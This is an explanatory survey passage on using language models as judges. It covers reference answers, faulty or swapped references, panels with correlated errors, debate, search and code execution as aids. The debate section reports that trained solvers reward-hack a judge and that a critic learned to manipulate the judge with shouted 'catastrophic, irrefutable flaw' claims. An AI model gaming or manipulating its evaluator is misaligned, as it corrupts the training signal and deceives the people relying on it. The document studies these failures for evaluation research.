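A finance question from the study by Krumdick and colleagues shows how a reference answer can help a judge. A company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 at the end. The task is to work out the expense it should report for 2023. The accounting rule for low-value leases spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A plausible wrong answer is $3,000, the amount the company paid that year. Without a reference answer, a judge has to apply the rule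 to reject $3,000, but with $7,875 in its prompt it only has to compare the two numbers.

Comparing an answer with the reference can still take some thought. Suppose the reference gives $7,875, and an answer recommends adding an accrued expense of $4,875 to the $3,000 already paid. The total is the same, but a judge that only looks for a matching number would reject the answer.

### Questions the judge can't answer

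Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions of this kind, with worked answers, and each question took about an hour to write and check. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting the reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. Graders had to mark a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

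Five of the six models, all from 2024, then served as judges. They had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate those each judge got right from those it got wrong. The judges worked with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written one. The table shows Cohen's kappa between judges and graders in pairwise grading, where each pair contained one right and one wrong response.

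| Pairwise grading | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own | Couldn't answer: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
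| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If we ignore ties, a kappa of 0.30 means GPT-4o picked the right response in 65% of the pairs, and 0.83 means it did so in about 91%. Without a reference, Phi-4 did no better than chance on the questions it couldn't answer.

Most of the drop in GPT-4o's kappa on questions it couldn't answer seems to come from not knowing the answer. Without a reference, its kappa was 0.48 lower on those questions than on the ones it could answer, but with the human reference the difference was only 0.09. Those questions are also harder, so the wrong responses to them might be more convincing, but if that were the main problem, the human reference wouldn't help so much.

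Using a judge's own answer as the reference helped when that answer was right. When it was wrong, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, although the margins of error (0.09 and 0.08) are wide enough that the fall could be chance. A self-generated reference is therefore least useful on questions the judge answers incorrectly, which are the ones where it most needs a reference.

The single-grading results show a similar pattern.

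| Single grading | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own | Couldn't answer: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
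| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

With a human reference, GPT-4o seems to judge better on questions it can't answer (kappa 0.81) than on those it can (0.59). This is probably because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, and when GPT-4o can answer a question, most of the other models probably can too. Its F1 scores on the two groups are almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.84. Because the mix can differ between the two halves of this table, comparing them is less reliable than in pairwise grading, where the mix is always even.

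A good reference can make up for a weaker judge. Over all the questions in single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 when given human references, while the much stronger GPT-4o had 0.47 without them. The judge still has to understand what it is comparing. Choosing the response whose wording overlapped more with the human reference gave a pairwise kappa of 0.28 with the best of three standard formulas. Yi 1.5 34B, the weakest judge, reached 0.56 with the same references, even on questions it couldn't answer.

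The study probably overstates the benefit of human references somewhat. The graders saw the same references as the judges and were told to treat them as correct. If a reference was wrong or too narrow, a judge that followed it would make the same mistake as the graders, and the study would count this as agreement.

A 2026 judge could answer more of these questions correctly, so it would need the reference less often. We can't tell from the study whether it would be any better at grading answers to the questions it still gets wrong.

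### Removing the reference, and what it doesn't fix

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured how much a reference helps on a wider range of questions. Their test has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong response. At least two people checked every label. They gave twelve Llama and Qwen judges the responses one at a time, with and without the reference answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

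| Accuracy (%) | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.8 | 80.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2 | 44.5 |

Removing the reference raised Qwen3-32B's error rate from 4.2% to 21.1%, so the reference prevented about four in five of its mistakes. Qwen3-8B with a reference easily beat the largest model without one. Llama 3.2 1B scored below chance with or without a reference, so a reference doesn't help a judge that can't do the comparison.

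Yan and colleagues describe the loss as about 5 to 18%, but it was 19 points for Qwen3-1.7B, and Llama 3.2 1B gained slightly.

Judges given a reference still make mistakes, mostly on answers that can be written in several ways. GPT-4o, for example, scored 98.2% on multiple-choice questions with one right option, but 87.1% when the answer was a list of values and 78.1% when it was an equation. Judges often rejected a list because its values were in a different order from the reference's, even when order didn't matter. They also rejected expressions that would match the reference once simplified.

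A second test, VerifyBench-Hard, consists of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges split three to two. Of these responses, 709 are wrong, so a judge that rejected all of them would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, and gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from 2025, scored 87.9%. The results show that judges can disagree even when they have a correct reference, but they don't measure how often judges make mistakes in ordinary use, because the responses are unusual by design.

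These differences also affect training. When Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several judges providing the reward, the judges that did better on VerifyBench produced larger gains in mathematics. Some of the weaker judges made the model worse, even though they had the reference answers.

### When the reference is wrong

GPT-4 generated the original reference answers for MT-Bench's math and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

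One of the questions asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference uses the standard formula:

$$\text{area} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|x_1(y_2-y_3) + x_2(y_3-y_1) + x_3(y_1-y_2)\bigr|$$

The first term is 0, the second is −1 × 3 = −3, and the third is 3 × (−1) = −3. They add up to −6, so the area is 3. GPT-4 set this up correctly but wrote the second term as +3, so it got an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on one line. They don't, since (0, 0) and (3, 3) are on the line $y = x$ and (−1, 1) isn't.

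A judge that trusts this reference will reject the correct answer, 3, and accept 0. If a judge only compares answers with the reference, its error rates depend on the reference's mistakes just as they would depend on its own mistakes if it accepted only answers that matched the one it worked out itself. If 10% of the references had the wrong final answer, a model that answered everything correctly would score 90%. A weaker model could outscore it by making the same mistakes as the references, which is a concern when another language model wrote the references.

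Krumdick and colleagues also tested deliberately faulty references, which people made by editing the human references to change the final answer while keeping the style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 when given the original human references, 0.46 when given no reference, and 0.21 when given the edited ones. A subtly wrong reference was much worse than none because the judges mostly followed it and rejected right answers.

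A reference taken from a different question did no such damage, with a kappa of 0.50, presumably because the judges could tell that it was irrelevant. But irrelevant material can still mislead a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in answers based on retrieved passages. It raised 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer when it saw the true passages, 12.4 when it saw no passages, and 20.9 when it saw passages from another question of the same type.

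Experts may not need to write every reference. When the reference was a GPT-4o answer that experts had marked correct, kappa was 0.61, and the difference from 0.69 is within the margins of error. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so experts would have to write answers to only about 50 of the 160. But they would still have to check all of GPT-4o's answers, which in a subject like accounting can take almost as much knowledge as writing them.

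Reference answers can contain small errors even after experts check them. One finance reference gives $183,160,000 divided by $550,750,000 as 33.24%, but the correct result is 33.26%. Both round to 33%, and the grading instructions allow for rounding, so a sensible judge would ignore the difference.

### When the judge ignores the reference

A judge can rely too much on its reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges can also disregard a reference that contradicts what they learned in training.

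In one study, researchers replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones. When the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible substitute was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random one was an unrelated person, such as Joyce John II. The judge then graded one answer that named Buffon and another that named the substitute. The study treated the reference as correct, so with Lehmann as the reference, the judge was supposed to accept Lehmann and reject Buffon.

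The table shows the accuracy of six of the thirteen judges on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The first figure in each pair is with the original reference, and the second is with the swapped one.

| Accuracy (%) | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7 → 35.1 | 84.7 → 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
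| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

A judge that relied on its own knowledge instead of the swapped reference would score close to zero, because it would accept the true answer and reject the substitute. A judge that rejected both answers would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what it would score if it rejected both, and Lee and colleagues found that judges most often went wrong by rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.2%, so it must have accepted at least 27.6% of the true answers even though the reference contradicted them.

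The judges' own beliefs seem to be the cause. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own answer, accuracy barely changed. Swaps involving famous people lowered accuracy more than swaps involving obscure ones. Swaps on questions about fast-changing facts lowered it little, probably because the judges were less sure of those answers.

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that strong judges remain vulnerable and larger models are no safer holds for the older judges in the table, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Reasoning also helped Qwen3-30B a great deal. On SciQ, however, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the loss from random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points, although it reduced the loss from plausible ones. A more direct instruction to follow the reference cut the loss from random swaps to 34.1 points.

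### When is it right to overrule a reference?

The swapped-reference study measures whether a judge follows the reference, so a judge that rejects an absurd substitute fails the test even though it is factually right. GPT-4o also rejected a wrong reference in the study by Krumdick and colleagues. They had told it in the prompt that the reference was always correct, but when one edited reference swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, GPT-4o pointed out the error and accepted a correct response from Phi-4. The researchers saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o. In most of the other cases where a judge accepted a right answer despite a wrong reference, it had compared the answer with the reference poorly.

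Which side to trust depends on how often each is wrong. Let $e$ be the share of wrong references and $b$ the share of questions the judge would get wrong by itself. If their mistakes are independent and one of them is right, the odds in favour of the reference when they disagree are

$$\frac{(1-e)\,b}{e\,(1-b)}$$

GPT-4o got about 32% of the finance questions wrong. If 2% of the expert references were wrong, the reference would be right about 23 times as often as GPT-4o when they disagreed. But if a model wrote the references and 20% were wrong, a newer judge that got only 5% of the questions wrong would be right almost five times as often as the reference when they disagreed. As judges improve, unchecked references from older models become more likely to mislead them.

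These are averages, and a particular disagreement may offer better evidence about whether the reference is right. A judge can prove that the triangle's area isn't zero by showing that (−1, 1) is not on the line through the other two points. It can't similarly check a reference that names this year's champion or states a company's refund policy. Such a reference may be newer than the judge's training data or may itself set the rule, so the judge should follow it even if it contradicts what the judge learned.

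Newer judges may make faulty references harder to notice. GPT-5 followed even randomly swapped references almost every time. If it treats all references that way, it would also mark a correct area of 3 as wrong whenever the reference gave 0. GPT-4o follows references less consistently, so some faulty ones show up as disagreements.

A better arrangement is to have the judge report a conflict with the reference without settling it. Krumdick and colleagues asked their human graders to describe any error they found in a reference in a notes box, but still grade as if the reference were right. A judge could likewise grade answers by the reference and flag any reference that looks wrong, and a person could check the flagged questions. This would take little extra work if the references were good, and a large number of flags would suggest that they weren't.

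### Questions with many good answers

All of this assumes that the reference contains the only right answer. A summary or a piece of advice has many acceptable versions, and a reference shows only one of them.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, which researchers at the company Hosho published in October 2026, tested both situations with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The first test used 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to questions with a single correct answer. The second used 632 sentences from news summaries, which people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the original article. In the table, "source" means the supporting knowledge for the questions and the original article for the summaries. The reference for each summary is another summary, written by a person. Some of the figures in the table are calculated from others in the paper.

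| What the judge saw | Questions: balanced accuracy | Summaries: balanced accuracy | Summaries: false sentences accepted | Summaries: true sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.645 | 0.565 | 7% | 80% |
| Source | 0.852 | 0.769 | 16% | 31% |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 | 5% | 85% |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 | 7% | 70% |

On the questions, the reference helped the judge more than the source did. Some of this advantage is automatic, because a right answer repeats the reference and is easy to accept. The judge rejected 4.4% of right answers when it had the reference, compared with about 15% when it had the source. The difference was smaller for wrong answers, of which the judge accepted 11.8% with the reference and 15% with the source.

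On the summaries, giving the judge the reference alone didn't help, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The judge rejected true sentences, probably because they weren't in the reference, but it didn't miss more errors. Suppose an article says that Ole Rømer moved to Paris in 1672 and announced in 1676 that light has a finite speed. If the reference summary mentions only the announcement, a sentence about the move will look unsupported, although the article confirms it.

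The judge could have checked such sentences in the article, but with both texts in the prompt it behaved more as if it had only the reference. The researchers suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one. They didn't test this explanation, and their summary result comes from one judge and one dataset. The result held up when they repeated the runs with the reference. They had also predicted it, but only in a private record that outsiders can't check.

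Other evidence from 2026 is more favourable to references on open-ended tasks, although the judges are older. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models, mostly from 2024, on choosing between two responses to the same instruction. The tasks came from five human-labelled datasets and included summaries, conversations and general requests. GPT-4o wrote the references.

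| Prompt | Average agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain, no reference | 72.3 |
| Detailed, no reference | 73.7 |
| Reference, little guidance | 74.0 |
| Reference, detailed guidance | 79.1 |

The researchers report a gain of 6.8 points from the first row to the last. The gain over their own detailed prompt without a reference is 5.4 points. Simply adding the reference did little. In the successful prompt, the researchers told the judge to check facts against the reference, assess how closely each response matched it, and penalize unnecessary additions.

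Weaker judges gained the most from a reference answer. Agreement rose from 61.2% to 69.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, and it fell slightly for Qwen 2.5 14B. To improve much, stronger judges needed better references. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 85.3% without a reference, 86.7% with one written by GPT-4o, and 88.6% after people corrected the references. A current judge might gain even less from a reference that another model wrote.

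These results don't necessarily conflict with the ones on news summaries. In a pairwise comparison, both responses usually contain details that the reference leaves out, so the penalties for those details partly cancel. In the news test, the judge gave a separate verdict on every extra detail. It also had the article, which was better evidence than the reference, and adding the reference seems to have made it rely less on the article. Many of the judges in the study by Shi and colleagues had only the instruction, so even an imperfect reference added useful information.

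The labels also differ, because Shi and colleagues measured agreement with human preferences. A reference can improve that agreement by showing what a suitable response looks like, even if its facts are no more reliable than the judge's. In one of their tests, references from Mistral Nemo raised the accuracy of a stronger judge, Llama 3.1 70B, from 80.3% to 85.0%.

Shi and colleagues then trained two small models on verdicts the models had produced themselves, with references from DeepSeek-V3. For Llama 3 8B, using the references raised the score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, from 67.5 to 73.1. Another language model assigns those scores without a verified answer, so the increase doesn't show that the trained model makes fewer errors. The references improved both models substantially in coding and mathematics, where a reference is most likely to determine the right answer.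 One of the models improved less on creative tasks.

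## Can stronger judges, panels, debate or tools replace a reference answer?

A reference answer gives the judge information it may not have. Without one, a developer can use a stronger judge, which may already know the answer or may work it out. A panel adds other models' opinions, and a debate adds arguments against the candidate answer. Tools add evidence from outside the models, such as a retrieved passage or a program's output.

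### Judges that think longer

Developers can often turn a model's reasoning on or off. Reasoning can help a judge find the missing subtraction in the divisibility question, but it is unlikely to produce a date that the judge never learned.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on the original RewardBench with reasoning on and off. They also tried to improve the judges that didn't reason, using methods that required different amounts of computation. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter judge, with computation relative to the plain prompt.

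| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics and code (%) | Average of four categories (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Three verdicts combined | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven labelled examples in the prompt | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning switched on | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

On mathematics and code, reasoning cut the judge's error rate from 22.9% to 3.9% while using less than three times the computation. It also made the judge harder to sway with length. When another model padded the wrong answers in that category, the judge's consistency was 95.1% with reasoning and 88.3% without.

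Reasoning also outperformed the reference answers, but those came from an older model and nobody had checked them, so this doesn't show that reasoning can replace verified answers. A judge needs some ability to begin with. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on the harder chat questions even with reasoning on.

### Replacing the judge with a newer one

Upgrading the judge is less predictable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on three sets of paired answers. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters reliably improved Qwen3 on two of the sets and raised its accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. No other increase in size made a statistically reliable difference. Neither did any new MiniMax release, and none differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 points.

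This seems to conflict with the large gains on JudgeBench between GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But each MiniMax release differs only slightly from the last, and LLMBar has only 419 pairs, so the study could easily miss a real gain of two or three points. The other two datasets record people's preferences, not correctness. The study is therefore weak evidence that newer judges are no better at finding mistakes, though it is a good reason to retest a judge after every upgrade.

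An unchanged judge can also fall behind as the models it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges trained specifically for grading. They built answer pairs the way JudgeBench does, from olympiad-style mathematics problems. The older models that wrote the answers solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones solved 42 to 50%.

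Singh and colleagues trained three judge models on the older models' answers, each with three training methods. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer models' answers. Part of the drop may come from the questions, because the question-selection method picks harder ones for stronger models.

Retraining gives a fairer comparison because the test pairs stay the same. Judges trained on the newer answers did better on them in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 points, and lost at most 3.3 points on the older ones. But the training labels came from problems with known answers, so updating a judge this way requires more verified references.

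The judges also did worse on questions that hadn't appeared in their training. Their accuracy was lower in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points, even though the answers they judged were new to them for both sets of questions. They had probably learned some of the right answers to the training questions, which would have worked like a hidden reference.

### Panels that make the same mistakes

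A panel asks several judges and usually takes the majority verdict, so it costs several times as much as one judge. It corrects errors only if the judges make them on different answers. Suppose each judge accepts 30% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of three accept a wrong answer is

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 21.6\%$$

Now suppose that a fifth of the wrong answers fool every judge, and that each judge independently accepts 12.5% of the rest. Each judge still accepts 30% of all wrong answers (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125), but the panel does much worse.

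| Wrong answers accepted | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 30% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| Majority of nine | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| Only if all three accept | 2.7% | 20.2% |

When judges share the same mistakes, adding more judges of the same kind can never bring the error rate below 20%. Requiring a unanimous verdict hardly helps either, although it would almost eliminate independent mistakes.

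Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured how often three small judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) make the same mistakes. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made false versions by changing a number or a name. To leave out claims that were too hard, they counted only those that GPT-4o could recognise as false. Of the claims with a changed number, 15.9% were accepted by all three judges, compared with about 5% if their mistakes were independent. For changed names, the figures were 3.1% and about 0.2%.

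On the number claims, a unanimous verdict was no more trustworthy than a majority verdict. The majority accepted 58.1% of the true claims and 42.7% of the false ones, while all three judges accepted 27.3% of the true claims and 20.1% of the false ones. If half the claims were true, an accepted claim would be true about 58% of the time under either rule. But on the name claims, requiring unanimity raised that figure from 84% to 92%.

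Developers often use panels of judges and check only the verdicts on which the judges disagree. This can't catch an error that every judge makes. When Zhou and Lin gave the judges trusted evidence only for the numerical claims on which they had disagreed, the system still accepted 20.1% of the false numerical claims.

Asking one judge several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% on LLMBar with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for the MiniMax judges, where 1 would mean that the votes were always right or wrong together. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent. Similarly, the three judges in Zhou's experiment accepted many of the same wrong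 programs.

Even judges with very different designs can share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities instead of text, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had also rated. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident wrong ratings from each of seven datasets.

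The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong rating. The researchers expected 50.3%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong rating on comparable items. A panel using the median of the three ratings would have repeated Jev's error on at least 79 of the 84 items, because the median can differ from Jev's rating only if at least two of the three ratings do, and only 10 verdicts differed.

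Higher reasoning effort didn't help. Judges still repeated the error in 97.2% of verdicts, and the same vendors' more expensive models repeated it in 94.8%. No median panel in the study was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

Some of these shared errors may be errors in the human labels. In one example, two of three raters called an answer entirely accurate although it falsely claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. Jev and the language models all rated the answer only partially accurate, and the language models identified the false claim, but their verdicts count as wrong in the study. Many of the ratings also concern other qualities, such as grammar or how interesting a reply is. The study is therefore stronger evidence that judges make similar judgments than that they miss the same factual errors.

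### Adding a critic

In a debate, another model argues against the candidate answer before the judge decides. A critic of the solution that reaches 28 could point out that 24, 48, 72 and 96 each appear in both counts. The judge can check that objection more easily than it can find the error on its own. But a critic that tries to win will also object to correct solutions, so the judge has to tell good objections from bad ones.

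*VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025), from Haize Labs, a company that sells evaluation tools, had GPT-4o write arguments for and against each answer in a JudgeBench pair and then choose between the answers. This method scored 63.6%, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4o alone. The arguments took four extra model calls per pair, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher (64.3%) without them.

Some larger gains from debate may come from a weaker judge adopting a stronger one's view. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, two judges discussed each LLMBar pair for up to three rounds. When the weak Qwen3-4B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24.3 points from the first round to the last and reached 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself. When judges of similar strength debated, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 5 points.

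Even those numbers are doubtful, because the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't extract a verdict from a first-round reply. A later reply that it could read would then look like a change of mind. The researchers hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how often this happened, and they don't attribute the gains to debate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers used debate to make a judge's verdicts a safer training reward. One model solves competition mathematics problems and another criticises the solutions. The judge reads the solution and the criticism, then decides whether the solution is correct. Its verdict is the training reward, and the developers keep only the solver after training. The researchers measure the solver's true accuracy against the correct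 answers, which the judge never sees.

In every setup the researchers tried, the judge's reward kept rising without a critic, while true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. Debate raised peak accuracy enough to close about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers. For example, if those were 60% and 80%, debate would reach 69%.

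Comparing peak accuracy probably understates the benefit. A developer without the correct answers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked, because the judge's reward was still rising, and might train well past that point. The plateau matters as much as the higher peak because it makes the choice of when to stop less critical.

The critic pointed out real mistakes, but it also wrote in capital letters and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In early runs, it learned to manipulate the judge so well that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers prevented this by limiting the length of the critic's visible reply, which may also have stopped it from explaining some subtle errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against reasoning judges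 can still learn to exploit them.

A smaller experiment by the research group Arcadia Alignment suggests that the value of debate depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each of 28 questions, critiques of those solutions, and rebuttals to the critiques. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, was a weaker model that gave its verdict without reasoning. The researchers selected solutions by the judge's score and measured how many were correct.

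On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval lowered true accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step, critiques helped but rebuttals lowered accuracy. Giving the solver extra thinking text equal in length to the debate worked better than debate on the Lean proofs, but worse on the programming problems and on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

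The debaters had their hidden reasoning switched off, which probably weakened the critics. A critic often raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. A critic that could work through the solution in hidden reasoning before objecting might do better.

### Looking things up

Search can give a judge a fact that every model on the panel lacks. Zhou and Lin gave their three small judges the FEVER passages that supported the original claims. The panel then accepted all of the true claims and none of those with changed numbers or names. This is the best case for search, because someone had already found the right passage and the false claims directly contradicted it.

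They also tried a more realistic setup with scientific claims. A simple program searched research abstracts for the sentences whose words best matched a claim. To save effort, the system ran this search only when the panel had accepted a claim without seeing evidence, so the search could overturn an acceptance but not a rejection.

| Scientific claims | False claims accepted (%) | True claims accepted (%) |
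|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 21.1 | 59.5 |
| Best-matching sentence | 1.6 | 29.5 |
| Three best-matching sentences | 2.1 | 32.6 |

Showing the judges a single sentence from a search cut false acceptances by more than 90%, although the search found relevant evidence for only 30% of the false claims. So the judges must have rejected many false claims only because the sentence didn't support them. For the same reason, they rejected half of the true claims they had previously accepted.

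With the search, balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.64. But if half the claims were true, 95% of the claims the judges accepted would be true, up from 74%. The search therefore suits a system that publishes only claims it has confirmed. It would badly distort a benchmark score, because the judges would fail 70% of the true claims.

In this test, giving the judges evidence helped more than using larger judges. A panel of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B accepted 44 of the 190 false scientific claims, slightly more than the small panel. After Zhou and Lin showed it the published abstract for each of those 44 claims, the larger panel accepted only 2. These are all older models, and a 2026 judge would probably know more of the facts. But the result fits the earlier finding that what a judge is shown can matter more than the choice of judge.

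A web search engine would find relevant text more often than simple word matching, but it would also return unchecked pages. A page that gives the year of Rømer's announcement as 1667 would act as a wrong reference, which can do more harm than no reference. Copied errors make this worse because five pages with the same mistake can look like five sources, much as a panel can look like several independent opinions.

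Evidence can also make a judge miss an error it would otherwise catch. Zhou and Lin tested self-contradictory claims, which a judge can reject without looking anything up. The panel accepted 1.3% of these when given no evidence and 13.8% when given a trusted passage, perhaps because it compared each claim with the passage and paid less attention to whether the claim was consistent with itself.

Most of the cost is in finding trustworthy evidence, since the extra judge calls cost about a thousandth of a cent per claim. Using evidence to check only the claims the panel has already accepted saves some of that work, but true claims the panel rejected for lack of knowledge stay rejected. For the FEVER claims with changed numbers, this halved the judge calls that used evidence, but the system accepted 58.1% of the true claims, compared with 100% when the judges had evidence for every claim.

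### Running code

A judge that can run a program doesn't have to work out its output by reading the code. For example, running `hottest` on `[-8, -3, -5]` returns 0, which is wrong. Predicting the output without running the code is less reliable, and in the study by Moon and colleagues, writing test cases without running them helped only partly.

Code can also check some mathematics. This line counts the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 6 or 8:

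```python
sum(n % 6 == 0 or n % 8 == 0 for n in range(1, 101))
```

The program returns 24, which gives the judge a reference that doesn't depend on its own arithmetic but still depends on how it read the question. If the judge had written `and` instead of `or`, the program would have returned 4, and the judge could confidently reject the correct answer for not matching.

For a candidate program, the judge has to choose inputs that expose the bug. If a wrong program fails on a share $f$ of possible inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss the error is

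$$(1-f)^n$$

Suppose 2% of the temperature lists contain only values below zero. Fifty random tests would miss the bug in `hottest` 36% of the time. A single test with only below-zero temperatures would find it, but a judge that thinks of that case has already nearly found the bug by reading the code. The flawed patches in *SWE-Proof* show that weak tests are a problem in practice too.

The judge also needs to know the right output for each input, which it can't get by running the candidate program. Judges in CodeJudgeBench often picked the wrong expected output, and some of the tests that models wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* were invalid. A developer can reduce this risk by running each new test on a solution known to be correct, but that solution is itself a verified reference.
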